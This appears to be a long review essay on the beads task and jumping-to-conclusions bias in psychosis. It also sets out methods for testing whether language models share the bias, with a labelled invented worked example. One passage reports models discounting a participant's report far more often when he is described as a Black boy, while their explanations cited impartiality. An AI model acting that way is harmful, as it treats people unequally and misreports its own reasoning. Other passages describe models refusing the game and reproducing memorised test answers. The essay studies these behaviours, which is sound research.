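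The calculation also shows that one extra bead has no value unless the person is willing to draw more after it. After a pink bead, a second pink bead leaves the answer unchanged and a green one makes both answers equally likely, so the overall chance of error after exactly two beads is still 0.15. Someone who thinks only one bead ahead will see no reason to draw again, even at a tiny cost, so short-sightedness is another possible cause of early decisions. *Reflection impulsivity in binge drinking* reports that binge drinkers also decide early in the beads task and, based on a fitted computational model, attributes this to less thinking ahead, with no sign of a higher cost per bead.

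The same derivation works for other jars:

| Jars | Chance of error after one bead | Chance of error at a lead of two | Average further draws | Stop at once if a bead costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.44 | 6.1% of the loss |
| 85:15 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 1.68 | 7.1% of the loss |
| 75:25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.20 | 6.8% of the loss |
| 60:40 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 2.85 | 3.2% of the loss |

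Drawing more beads from harder jars is not always the better choice. If each bead has a price of 5 per cent, it is best to continue past the first bead with the 85:15 jars but to stop after one with the 60:40 jars, because each bead from the harder jars improves the answer so little. Patients in So and Kwok's study did not draw more from harder jars, but this is clearly a mistake only when beads are free or cheap. Beads were free in that study, though participants may still have had other reasons to stop early, such as boredom or a wish to leave.

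### High cost or noisy choices

Participants in the classic task don't pay for beads or lose money for wrong answers, so researchers have to infer any subjective cost from their choices. Moutoussis, Bentall and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian modelling of Jumping-to-Conclusions bias in delusional patients*, fitted a cost per bead and a noise parameter to data from an earlier study of patients with long-standing schizophrenia. They had expected the patients to act as if each bead had a high cost, but noise better explained how the patients differed from healthy people. They concluded that an exaggerated cost was unlikely to be the cause.

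Ermakova, Gileadi and colleagues (2019), in *Cost Evaluation During Decision-Making in Patients at Early Stages of Psychosis*, tested the question more directly by attaching a penalty to seeing more evidence. They compared 31 healthy people with 31 people who had either a first episode of psychosis or milder symptoms that put them at risk of one. Participants saw fish drawn from one of two lakes, each containing fish of two colours in a 60:40 ratio, and could see up to 20 fish before deciding which lake they came from. The payoffs changed over four blocks of ten trials.

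Ermakova and colleagues also calculated what an ideal player would do. They worked backwards from the twentieth fish, when the player must name one of the two lakes. From the values of those two choices, they calculated the value of asking for the twentieth fish, then used that to calculate the value of asking for the nineteenth, and so on back to the first.

| Block | Payoff | Healthy people, average fish | Patients, average fish | Ideal player, average fish |
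|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Correct" or "incorrect" only | 12.0 | 8.1 | 20 |
| 2 | Win or lose 100 points | 12.7 | 9.2 | 20 |
| 3 | As block 2, with 5 points for each extra fish | 5.8 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | As block 2, with a price that rises by 5 points each time | 3.7 | 3.0 | 1 |

In block 3, a right answer scores 200 points more than a wrong one, and the player loses 5 points for each extra fish, which is 2.5 per cent of that difference. This is below the 3.2 per cent limit for 60:40 jars, so the ideal player waits for a lead of two.

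The patients halved their draws when fish began to cost points. This counts against a fixed threshold and against purely random answers, since neither would respond to the price. In block 2, where fish were free, the patients acted as if each one cost 3 points on average, while healthy people acted as if it cost practically nothing. In block 3, these fitted costs were 5.2 points for the patients and 1.6 for healthy people, so the patients' was closer to the real price. Patients with more severe symptoms had higher fitted costs in the first block (a correlation of 0.58), but their noise was not reliably higher.

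Noise probably still played some part. In block 3, the ideal player would be right 69 per cent of the time after seeing 3.5 fish on average. The patients saw slightly more fish but had only a 62 per cent chance of being right when they chose, so they must often have stopped at the wrong moment. Healthy people had the same problem to a lesser degree, with a 65 per cent chance of being right after 5.8 fish. The cost and noise parameters are also hard to separate in these data, because in the first block participants with a high fitted cost tended to have high fitted noise (correlation 0.7).

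Ermakova and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they tested different patients. The patients in the 2011 analysis had been ill for longer and had an average IQ of 92, compared with 102 in the newer study, and cognitive decline could make choices noisier. The newer task also kept every fish on the screen, which would reduce memory errors. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study included both kinds of patient.

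There is also evidence for a low decision threshold. *Psychotic‐Like Reasoning Styles in Patients With Borderline Personality Disorder* cites studies in which, on some tasks, people with schizophrenia gave similar probabilities to healthy people but decided at a lower probability. This agrees with Pytlik and colleagues' finding that patients inferred about as much from each fish as controls did. This evidence does not rule out that patients find drawing beads very burdensome, because that would also lead them to settle for a lower probability.

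### Evidence counted more than once

Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017) looked for the difference in how people weigh evidence. In *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, they used a task in which nobody could ask for more evidence, so neither the threshold nor the cost could affect the result. The 25 patients with schizophrenia and 25 healthy people first saw two baskets, whose sizes showed how strongly a fisherman preferred each of two lakes. They then saw the proportions of red and black fish in the lakes and were asked how likely a red fish was to have come from each lake.

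By Bayes' rule, the log odds from the baskets and the log odds from the fish should add up, each with a weight of 1. The patients' answers changed much more than this sum predicts. When the two lakes were nearly alike, a small difference in their proportions moved the patients' log odds by more than the evidence justified. Mistrust of the baskets cannot explain this, because even a patient who trusted the fish completely would give the fish a weight of only 1.

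Jardri and colleagues explain the excess by *circular inference*, in which evidence is counted more than once. A piece of evidence strengthens a belief, which then feeds back as if it were independent support. A bead from the 60:40 jars should add 0.41 to the log odds and give a probability of 0.60. Counted three times, it adds 1.22 and gives 0.77. A user who treats a chatbot's agreement as independent evidence makes a similar error, except that the belief feeds back through a conversation.

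For a single bead, circular inference has the same effect as an evidence weight above 1. They differ when people also have prior information. In circular inference, the evidence and the prior information distort each other instead of adding up independently, and the fish then have most influence when the baskets favour neither lake. The participants' answers showed this pattern. A formula with loops fitted the answers better than one with weights alone, even for the healthy group, so a moderate amount of double counting seems to be normal. The patients over-counted the fish far more than the healthy group did, and over-counting increased with the severity of their delusions (a correlation of 0.61). The study gives weaker support to the proposed cause, an imbalance between excitation and inhibition in the brain, because it recorded only the points participants marked on a scale, not their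 brain activity.

### Evidence that counts for too little

Three other studies suggest that beliefs change too little in response to evidence. Tan, Shou and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian model of the jumping-to-conclusions bias and its relationship to psychopathology*, gave twelve versions of the beads task to 50 people online and then to another 51. Participants in general raised their confidence in the correct jar more slowly than Bayes' rule requires, partly because they gave too much weight to beads of the rarer colour. Those with more delusion-like ideas were slower still, except in the first sample with the hardest jars (a 55:45 split), where the pattern reversed. Delusion-like ideas did not predict how many beads participants drew before deciding.

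Tan and colleagues calculated that a person's score for such ideas would have to be at least eight standard deviations above average for altered weighting to cause a hasty choice. Altered weighting is therefore unlikely to explain haste in the general population. However, they could not test the main alternative, that people differ in their threshold for choosing, because their computational model assumed that everyone chose once one jar was three times as likely as the other.

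Murphy, Krkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal are related to psychosis proneness*, did not let participants decide when to stop gathering evidence. They showed sequences of up to ten patterned patches to 90 people from the general population. Each patch's position was evidence about whether the active source was on the left or the right. The active source had a 10 per cent chance of switching after each patch. At the end of each sequence, participants had to say which source was active. Late patches should count for more because early ones may come from a source that is no longer active.

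The 18 people with the most psychotic-like experiences gave the last two patches less weight and made noisier choices than the 18 people with the fewest. Murphy and colleagues interpret the weighting as a sign that early beliefs tend to persist. They add that the usual beads task may not distinguish biased weighting from a general readiness to commit to an answer or give up.

Model parameters can also be hard to estimate separately. The researchers discarded two versions of their computational model because neither could separate how often people thought the source switched from how much weight they gave to contrary evidence. Different combinations of the two produced nearly the same choices.

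The result hardest to reconcile with the standard account comes from Baker and colleagues, who tested 24 patients with schizophrenia and 21 healthy people. Each bead cost 30 cents, which was 2 per cent of the 15 dollars lost for a wrong answer. Participants had to pass a test of the instructions. The task lasted at least 30 minutes however quickly they chose, which removed the incentive to finish early.

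Patients with more severe delusions asked for *more* beads from the 60:40 jars (a correlation of 0.49) and were more often right. Those who decided early had milder delusions. Baker and colleagues trace the extra draws to a heavier prior weight, which makes people rely more on beliefs they formed early in the sequence. In the equation, however, a heavy prior weight delays the decision when the early beads point to the wrong jar but speeds it up when all the beads agree.

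Drawing more than others also has several possible causes. In *Transdiagnostic Anxiety-Related Increases in Information Sampling are Associated With Altered Valuation*, Rapp, Ashinoff and colleagues (2024) gave a similar task to 35 people with anxiety or compulsive disorders and 23 healthy people. More anxious people drew more, and the researchers linked this to how participants valued information and outcomes.

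Differences between the tasks may explain some of these conflicts. Jardri and colleagues' participants judged one fish at a time, so the study could not show whether people hold on to an early belief despite later evidence. A person could give the first bead too much weight and the rest too little, which would fit both Jardri and colleagues' results and those of Murphy and colleagues. The populations also differ, since Tan and colleagues and Murphy and colleagues tested volunteers from the general population.

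Neither point resolves the conflict between Baker and colleagues and Ermakova and colleagues. Both studies tested patients and charged for evidence, yet more severe symptoms went with more draws in one and fewer in the other. Baker and colleagues guarded better against confusion and impatience. But their correlation of 0.49 came from 24 patients, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.75, and the result needs repeating in a larger group. Researchers do not yet agree on any single parameter as a marker of delusions.

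### What it means for a language model to share the bias

The claim that a language model "shares" the bias of people with delusions could mean that the model behaves the same way, that it has the same fitted parameter, or that its behavior has the same cause.

A language model shares the behaviour of deluded patients if it chooses a jar after one or two beads about as often as they do. Counting draws is enough to show this, but it gives little evidence about the model's reasoning. A model that answered at random or misread the instructions could show the same behaviour. Binge drinkers also share it, apparently for a different reason than deluded patients.

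The claim that patients and a language model share a parameter is stronger, because it requires the same formula to fit both on the same task, with the same parameter departing from its correct value in the same direction. Behavioural tests can support this claim if they collect probabilities as well as choices and vary the price of evidence. Researchers should also simulate answers from known parameters and check that the fitting method recovers those parameters, as Murphy and colleagues did.

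Even then, researchers making the claim have to name the human study they are relying on, because the findings differ. A language model with an evidence weight of 1.5 would resemble Jardri and colleagues' patients, but not Tan and colleagues' volunteers with delusion-like ideas, who mostly updated their beliefs too little.

Behaviour alone cannot establish that the same process produces a parameter in people and in language models. Ermakova and colleagues list several reasons why a patient might act as if evidence had a high cost, including discomfort with uncertainty and embarrassment at seeming to need more information. A language model might have the same fitted cost because its training favoured short answers. Jardri and colleagues found that people with poorer working memory gave less weight to the baskets, which had disappeared from the screen. If a language model still had the basket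 information in its prompt, the same low weight would need another explanation.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, point out that text or behaviour resembling a symptom does not necessarily reveal the computation behind it. They looked for more direct evidence of such computations inside twelve language models, focusing on symptoms of depression and mania. They first identified patterns of internal activity that matched symptoms such as guilt or low mood. Then they artificially strengthened one pattern while the model repeatedly answered 30 questions, seeing only its previous answers to the other 29 when it answered each one. Related patterns became more active, and many stayed active after the researchers stopped intervening.

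This is better evidence about causes than a transcript, because the researchers changed something inside the language model and observed the effect. But there are other possible explanations. Writing about guilt often mentions low mood as well, so one pattern might activate another because the topics often appear together. Lee and colleagues consider this and other alternatives, and argue that each alternative either complements their explanation or fits the data less well.

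A similar experiment on the beads task would look for internal activity that tracks the log odds or the readiness to stop, alter it, and check whether the number of draws and the stated probabilities change as the equation predicts. If they do, the experiment would have found a cause of the language model's early decisions. We could call it a shared cause only if we also knew why patients decide early, which the human studies have not settled. Behavioural tests can still show that a language model errs by stopping too soon given the stated price of a draw or by overrating the evidence from each bead, whether or not patients make the same errors.

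## Setting up a beads task for a language model

To give a language model the beads task, a program describes the jars in text, reports each bead, and records the model's replies. Researchers testing whether a model stops drawing beads too soon or overrates evidence must settle several details in advance, because each can change the score.

### Two versions of the game

In a *rating version*, the program fixes the number of beads and after each one asks the model for the probability that the jar is the mostly pink one, so the threshold doesn't affect the answers. In a *stopping version*, the model either names a jar or draws again after each bead, without giving probabilities. Once the researcher has measured the weighting with the rating version, they can work out the threshold from the draws in the stopping version.

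The Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children, a large British study, used the same pair of tasks with people. According to CLOSER's catalogue page *ALSPAC*, 3,525 members took part at about age 24. They played a stopping version five times with 80:20 jars and up to ten beads, and rated 30 beads on a sliding scale from "Red sure" to "Blue sure". A model should give a number instead, because "quite sure" has no exact equivalent in log odds.

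*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates sampling from inference in another way. In its text game, one of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others show it half the time. The player presses buttons 2 to 15 times and then says which one is biased. The researchers replace each player's final answer with the best answer available from the same evidence. The improvement measures the effect of poor inference, and the remaining shortfall against an ideal player measures the effect of poor sampling. But the program sets the number of presses, so this game cannot show when a model would choose to stop.

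The two versions should run in separate conversations, because one question can affect the answer to another. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that changing the order of the probability questions changed the answers from all three sources it compared. The timing of the question may matter too. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths studied whether the position of evidence matters more when the question comes during the evidence or only at the end, and found that many models differed from people. Some rating games should therefore include only one question, after the last bead.

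The program should also ask the model for a probability before the first bead. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures how far evidence moves a model from its own starting belief, so that a prior leaning towards one answer isn't counted as a response to evidence.

All this assumes that a model's stated probability is a fair measure of what guides its choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested that assumption with 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including screening for kidney disease. For the best models, one stated probability predicted the other answers over 90 per cent as well as all the remaining responses combined. It predicted them much less well for weak models, so their thresholds will be less certain.

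### The price of a bead

If drawing beads carries no penalty and nothing depends on the answer, no number of draws is wrong. The instructions therefore have to state the penalties for drawing a bead and for making a mistake. Human studies offer templates. In *Autistic traits influence the strategic diversity of information sampling*, a correct answer earned 10 points and each bead deducted 0, 0.1 or 0.4 points. In *Haste makes waste*, a study of people with restless legs syndrome, a correct answer also earned 10 points and each extra bead deducted 0.2.

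For a model, the instruction might be: "You earn 100 points for the right jar and nothing for the wrong one. Every bead costs 2 points. You may draw as many as you like." The calculation used earlier to find when one bead is enough then gives the best point at which to stop:

| Jars | 1 point per bead | 2 points per bead | 5 points per bead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85:15 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 2 |
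| 75:25 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 2 |
| 60:40 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 1 |

A model that always waited for a lead of two would be right in four of the nine cells, so a test with one pair of jars and one price could easily miss a fixed habit. If the program limits the number of draws, the best stopping point changes near the limit, so the researcher has to calculate it by working backwards from the last bead, as Ermakova and colleagues did.

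The points are worth nothing to a model, so the price is only an instruction, which the model may not follow. Smolin and Wilder presented equivalent decisions as a probability threshold, as penalties for two kinds of error, and as a bet. For example, a threshold of 20 per cent is equivalent to penalising a missed case four times as heavily as a false alarm. Of the three models whose thresholds they plot, the strongest came closest to following the instructions. The weaker ones applied different thresholds to equivalent decisions, and models often required more certainty before betting. A beads test can check for this inconsistency by also stating the price as "a wrong answer costs as much as 50 beads", which describes the same game.

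### The setting of the test

Even details unrelated to the jars or the payoffs may change how many beads people draw. Klevjer and Pfuhl (2023), in *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making*, compared four samples totaling 336 students at a Norwegian university. Two samples played with 85:15 urns, one individually and the other in groups of six to ten. The other two played the fish version with 80:20 ponds, one in groups and the other alone online.

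| Task and setting | Average draws | Chose after one draw | Chose after one or two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urns, tested alone | 4.5 | 16% | 25% |
| Urns, tested in groups | 5.3 | 33% | 47% |
| Fish, tested in groups | 3.5 | 21% | 40% |
| Fish, alone online | 3.3 | 30% | 45% |

With the urns, the share of students who jumped to conclusions was 22 percentage points higher in group sessions. The gap between patients with psychosis and healthy people in Dudley and colleagues' pooled studies was 19 points. Changing the setting for healthy students therefore made as large a difference as the one researchers attribute to psychosis. The average number of draws did not differ reliably, because the group sessions also included more students who made many draws. Klevjer and Pfuhl suggest that students in groups may have heard others typing and assumed that speed was a sign of doing well.

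The setting may not be the whole explanation. The students tested alone with the urns were also the only ones paid instead of given course credit, and their sessions took place more than a year before the group sessions with the urns. The fish version showed no clear effect of setting, but participants also had to give probabilities and watch all ten fish, so deciding early saved no time. We cannot tell which of these differences mattered.

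A model can't overhear neighbours, but before the game begins it may receive an instruction to be brief or a description of itself as a helpful assistant. Either could plausibly affect when it stops drawing beads. A researcher can test these influences more cleanly than Klevjer and Pfuhl could, by changing one sentence of the prompt at a time and replaying the same beads.

### One bead per message

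The main version should deliver one bead per message, since the human task also presents beads one at a time. In the rating version, this leaves the model's earlier answers in the conversation. A model that has written "75%" may stick close to that figure, so its next rating would reflect its earlier answer as well as the new bead.

As a control, the program starts a new conversation and gives all the beads so far in a single message. Under Bayes' rule, the answer should be the same either way. If a model overweights beads only when they arrive one at a time, the cause is probably the conversation rather than how the model interprets each bead. A further control removes the earlier answers but keeps the beads in separate messages.

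The order of the beads should not affect a model's final belief, though it does for some models. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave language models the same observations in different orders and found that they could end with different beliefs, while a standard statistical method always reached the same one.

A version of the task that gives only the totals, such as "seven pink, three green", is also worth running. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models lists of coin tosses and summaries of the same tosses. They chose cases in which a model gave nearly the same estimate from both, then added 16 new tosses. In five of six models, the two estimates then moved by clearly different amounts. A researcher who tested only totals could therefore misjudge how much weight a model gives to beads it sees one by one.

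### Jars the model has not read about

Descriptions of the beads task have been published since the 1980s, and a model's training data probably include many of them, with the 85:15 jars and the usual results. Exposure to a test or its answers during training is called *training-data contamination*. A model might then repeat what participants are supposed to do, or what Bayes' rule gives for the standard jars, without considering the evidence from the beads it is shown.

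Contamination is well documented for other psychological tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four common questionnaires. The models could recall questions, score the answers, and adjust their own answers to reach a target score.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tests for the problem by running each experiment with and without its name in the prompt, and with either the textbook content or invented content of the same structure. One of the experiments was Asch's conformity study, in which other people give an obviously wrong answer before the participant replies. The model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt left out the experiment's name. With the name, it did so in 83 per cent of textbook trials and 39 per cent of invented ones. The name may have hinted at the expected answer, so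 the result does not prove that the model remembered the study, but it does show that naming an experiment in the prompt can create the bias the test is meant to measure.

For the beads task, this means leaving out terms such as "jumping to conclusions" in most games, varying the colours and ratios, and replacing the jars with, for example, two factories that make different proportions of striped buttons. Changing the nouns may not be enough, as *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a minor variation on a familiar task, such as renaming the characters, might still count as contamination.

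A stronger check changes the arithmetic. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes how models often give the standard answer to a familiar puzzle and miss a small change that makes it wrong. Klevjer and Pfuhl gave one of their samples a suitable variation, in which one urn had an 85:15 mix and the other was evenly split. If the colours are pink and green, the likelihood ratios in favour of the mostly pink urn are:

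pink bead: 0.85 / 0.50 = 1.7

green bead: 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.3

One green bead now outweighs two pink ones, because the odds after all three are 1.7 × 1.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.87, a probability of 0.46. A model that applied the standard rule would cancel the green bead against one pink bead and answer 0.85.

### Written reasoning and token probabilities

Many models can produce *extended reasoning*, text in which they work through a problem before answering. The test should run with and without it, because a model that writes out a tally may be doing something different from one that answers at once. Li and colleagues found that models answering directly gave a summary of 64 coin tosses the weight of anywhere from 9 to 151 tosses. Three models that reasoned first wrote out the counts and gave the summary the weight of 58 to 67 tosses. Some products don't let the user turn reasoning off, so the researcher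 has to record which setting each result comes from.

Stated probabilities can also be compared with *token probabilities*. A language model generates text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Some models let researchers read these numbers. The probability of the token "pink" in answer to "Which jar is it?" is not the probability that the jar is mostly pink, since a perfect reasoner who was 75 per cent sure would say "pink" every time. A better prompt asks the model to continue the sequence of beads. With 75:25 jars, if P is the probability of the pink jar:

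probability that the next bead is pink = 0.75 × P + 0.25 × (1 − P) = 0.25 + 0.5 × P

A token probability of 0.70 for a pink bead therefore corresponds to a P of 0.90. Li and colleagues use these token probabilities only when those of the permitted answers add up to at least 0.3, because below that the model would probably have written something else.

When the two measures disagree, neither is necessarily the model's real belief. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that how researchers compare the measures can change which one looks more accurate. Stated probabilities are more relevant to a chatbot's users, who see only the text.

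### Sequences, option order and repetitions

Klevjer and Pfuhl's first urn trial used a fixed sequence that began with nine yellow beads, so hardly anyone saw contrary evidence before choosing. A model can play hundreds of games, so the program should pick a jar at random for each game and draw a random sequence of beads from it. It should then reuse those sequences in every condition, so that a difference between conditions cannot come from different draws.

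The order of the options needs balancing too. In *Cards Against LLMs* (2026), which asked models to pick the funniest card from ten, all five models favoured certain positions in the list. A model that favoured the last option would look patient if "draw again" always came last and hasty if a jar always did. The two jars and "draw again" can be listed in six orders, and each should appear equally often.

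The number of games depends on the precision required. In Bose's data, 160 answers give a 95 per cent interval of about 8 percentage points either side of a rate near one half. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps testing where estimates are uncertain and stops where they are precise. In one evaluation with 200 questions and ten planned repetitions of each, it cut the number of trials by 57 to 97 per cent, depending on the setting, without changing the overall conclusions.

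### A worked example with invented data

The data in this example are invented. Two models play with 75:25 jars, where each bead multiplies or divides the odds by 3 and so changes the log odds by 1.10. A right answer earns 100 points and every bead costs 2. These are their answers to one sequence in the rating version:

| Bead | Correct probability | Correct log odds | Model A states | A's log odds | Model B states | B's log odds |
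|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Green | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Pink | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 1.15 | 0.83 | 1.59 |
| Pink | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.97 | 3.48 |
| Pink | 0.96 | 3.30 | 0.96 | 3.18 | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| Green | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.89 | 2.09 | 0.96 | 3.18 |

The evidence weight is the slope of the line that best predicts the reported log odds from the correct ones. For a line through zero, the formula is:

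evidence weight = sum of (correct × reported) ÷ sum of (correct × correct)

Model A: 22.3 / 22.9 = 0.97

Model B: 33.4 / 22.9 = 1.46

Model A gives each bead almost the correct weight, while Model B gives each bead nearly one and a half times the correct weight. A real analysis would use many sequences and would not force the line through zero, because an offset from zero would reveal a preference for one colour.

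In the stopping version, the researcher counts how often each model names a jar at each lead:

| Lead | Model A names a jar | Model B names a jar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bead | 40% | 0% |
| 2 beads | 90% | 20% |
| 3 beads | 100% | 90% |
| 4 beads | – | 100% |

The threshold is the belief at which a model names a jar half the time. Model A's log odds are about 0.97 × 1.10 = 1.07 at a lead of one, where it names a jar 40 per cent of the time, and 2.14 at a lead of two, where it names one 90 per cent of the time. Fifty per cent is one fifth of the way from 40 to 90, so the threshold is one fifth of the way from 1.07 to 2.14, which is 1.28, or a probability of 0.78. The same steps for Model B, between leads of two and three, give a threshold of 3.89, or a probability of 0.98. With more data, the researcher would fit a smooth curve to the choices, as Smolin and Wilder do, and read off the point where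 it crosses one half.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Ideal player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence weight | 0.97 | 1.46 | 1 |
| Threshold | 0.78 | 0.98 | Between 0.90 and 0.96 |
| Average beads | 2.1 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Right answers | 82% | 95% | 96% |
| Average points | 78.1 | 84.7 | 85.3 |

Model A weighs the evidence correctly but stops early, so it would do better if it drew more beads. Model B overweights the evidence, but it also requires a high probability before it stops, so it draws about as many beads as the ideal player and loses less than a point per game. A test that counted only draws or points would miss the overweighting. At a lead of two beads, Model B reports a probability of about 0.96 when the correct figure is 0.90, so a user who relied on its answer would expect an error one time in 25 instead of one in ten.

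A single slope can also hide two errors that cancel. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) found that people overreacted to each new informative signal while their overall beliefs were pulled back towards 50 per cent. Suppose a model counts each new bead as 1.2 beads but keeps only 0.8 of its previous log odds. After three pink beads its total is 2.9 beads, close to the correct 3, and the slope over those three answers is 1.02. The researcher separates the errors by predicting each answer from the previous answer and the new bead, which gives the prior weight and the evidence weight in Baker and colleagues' equation.

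An answer of 100 per cent has infinite log odds, so it cannot be used directly in the regression. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, first limits answers to between 0.5 and 99.5 per cent, which caps the log odds at 5.29. Model B would exceed this cap at a lead of four, which would make its estimated slope too low, so the rating version should rely mainly on short leads.

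### How the results can mislead

**Calculation in place of judgement.** A model may recognise a Bayes problem and solve it mathematically. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), which used a task with urns and coloured chips, nine of the ten model configurations combined the evidence correctly to within rounding. In the beads task, this would show as a slope of almost exactly 1, hardly any scatter, and often a formula in the written reasoning. Such a result is good evidence that the model can do the calculation, but not of how it weighs facts stated without percentages. Putting the numbers into ordinary prose makes calculation less automatic. Jhang found slopes near 1 when the numbers were clearly laid out, even with the small model Qwen3-8B. When the problem was told as a story and the model had to estimate the answer directly, Qwen3-8B was off by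 an average of 30 percentage points, though on only four problems.

A model can give the right answer by copying a number from the instructions. After one pink bead from 75:25 jars, the correct probability is 0.75, which is already in the instructions. Copying shows up when pink leads by two beads, because the answer stays at 0.75 when it should rise to 0.90. Jhang asked for answers on unusual scales, such as 0 to 13, to discourage copying. Fewer answers matched numbers in the problem, but the errors grew, so it is better to keep percentages and look at longer leads.

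A model may refuse to play, particularly if the cover story involves illness or crime. If it refuses more often in one condition, the remaining answers are not comparable across conditions. In one of Bose's experiments, on favouritism between groups, gpt-oss-120B refused 24 per cent of the time in one condition and about 2 per cent when the prompt also gave it a personality. Bose's program first recorded these refusals as formatting errors because it did not recognise curly apostrophes. The researcher should count refusals separately for each condition and read a sample of the rejected replies. Jhang also checks whether a result holds when every missing probability is set to the least favourable value, 0 or 100 per cent.

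Formatting errors can be mistaken for hasty decisions. A reply such as "probably pink, but I would draw again" both names a jar and requests another bead, but a program that searches for the first colour would record it as a choice. Such errors tend to produce choices after one bead that do not match the stated probabilities, and they should become rarer when the program requires a single letter. Guiomar and colleagues report invalid choices separately from poor ones, and found that extended reasoning made invalid choices less common. Reasoning could therefore make a model seem more careful when it has only made the replies easier for the program to parse.

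**One model treated as many participants.** A thousand games with one model measure that model precisely, but they are not a sample of a thousand people. Bose points out that repeated answers from one model vary much less than answers from a human sample. A sign of this is that replays of a sequence nearly always stop at the same bead, whereas Klevjer and Pfuhl's students stopped anywhere from the first bead to the twentieth. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) used a setting that removes random variation from the replies, so repeating a prompt adds no information. Answers within one conversation are also related. Smolin and Wilder found that about half the variation in a model's stated probabilities for the same case came from differences in the reasoning it wrote first. The margin of error should therefore be calculated from differences between sequences and wordings,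 and a claim about language models in general needs many models. Some models are versions of one another and so not fully independent, which Coda-Forno and colleagues allowed for when they compared 35 of them.

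## Results when evidence arrives one item at a time

No published study appears to have given language models the classic beads task and scored them as clinicians score patients, by draws to decision and choices after one or two beads. *Evaluating Cognitive Bias in Psychosis* (Gutierrez Alvarez, Barajas and Ayesa, 2025) sounds closest, but it used language models to rate transcripts of Spanish speech for signs of jumping to conclusions and did not test the models themselves for that bias.

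Other experiments test parts of what the beads task measures. Some fix the amount of evidence, so they show how a model weighs evidence but not when it would stop gathering it. Others let the model decide when to stop, but the right stopping point is usually harder to determine.

### Known odds and a fixed sample

The experiment most like the two jars is in *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025), which used bingo cages in a design taken from older studies of people. The player knows the mix of balls in each of two cages and the chance that the experimenter picked each one, sees a sample such as six balls, and says which cage the sample more likely came from. A player's score is their expected rate of correct choices divided by the best possible rate. People scored above 96 per cent. GPT-3.5 did 12.1 per cent worse than people in one experiment and 21.9 per cent worse in a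 harder one. GPT-4 roughly equalled people, GPT-4o did slightly better than them, and o1 scored close to 100 per cent.

The written answers showed why the older models failed. GPT-3.5 often ignored the starting odds, while GPT-4 generally applied Bayes' rule but made mistakes in the algebra. All these models are now several generations old. If a current model chose the wrong jar when the prompt stated the proportions, it would probably not be because it couldn't do the calculation.

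GPT-5's probability estimates are also more consistent with one another than people's. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, used 78 questions that American volunteers had answered before the 2020 presidential election, such as how likely Biden was to win Ohio, or to win both Ohio and Missouri. In each of 553 sessions, GPT-5 answered as someone with the age, gender, education and home state of one volunteer. A combination of two events can't be more likely than either event alone, but people broke this rule in 58.5 per cent of their judgements about combinations, compared with 18.8 per cent for GPT-5.

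The probability that Trump would win a state and the probability that Biden would win it should add up to 100 per cent. People's answers missed that total by 25 points on average, and GPT-5's missed it by almost nothing. GPT-5 could see its previous seven answers, and the six questions about single states came first, so it may have subtracted one answer from 100 to get the other.

Testing for consistency is a weak way to detect whether a model overrates evidence. A model that saw one pink bead from the 85:15 jars and reported 0.97 for the pink jar and 0.03 for the green one would pass, although the correct probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15.

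There is also evidence of models giving a piece of evidence too little weight. In the urn game from *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, the model sees one coloured chip itself and hears another participant report the colour of a second chip. The reports are true 80 per cent of the time, but the model has to estimate this. With 85:15 urns, such a report would still be worth a good deal:

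likelihood ratio = (0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.71 / 0.29 ≈ 2.4

The models gave the report an evidence weight of zero, treating it as worthless, in 13 per cent of sessions when the prompt did not describe the participant. The share was 17 per cent when the prompt described a white elementary-school boy and 77 per cent when it described a Black elementary-school boy. The models' explanations cited impartiality, but the information in the report should have changed their answers.

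### Choosing what to look at

Guiomar and colleagues compare people and models receiving evidence in steps in the most detail. In their four-button game, the biased button shows red with a probability of 0.9 and the others with a probability of 0.5. A red result therefore multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the biased one by 1.8 (0.9 / 0.5), and a green result multiplies them by 0.2 (0.1 / 0.5). Each button starts with a 0.25 probability of being the biased one, so one red result raises that probability to about 0.38 and one green result lowers it to about 0.06.

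In each round, the program hides up to three buttons and the player chooses from the rest. If it hides the button a player has been pressing out of habit, the player has to choose another, and that choice shows whether the evidence is guiding them.

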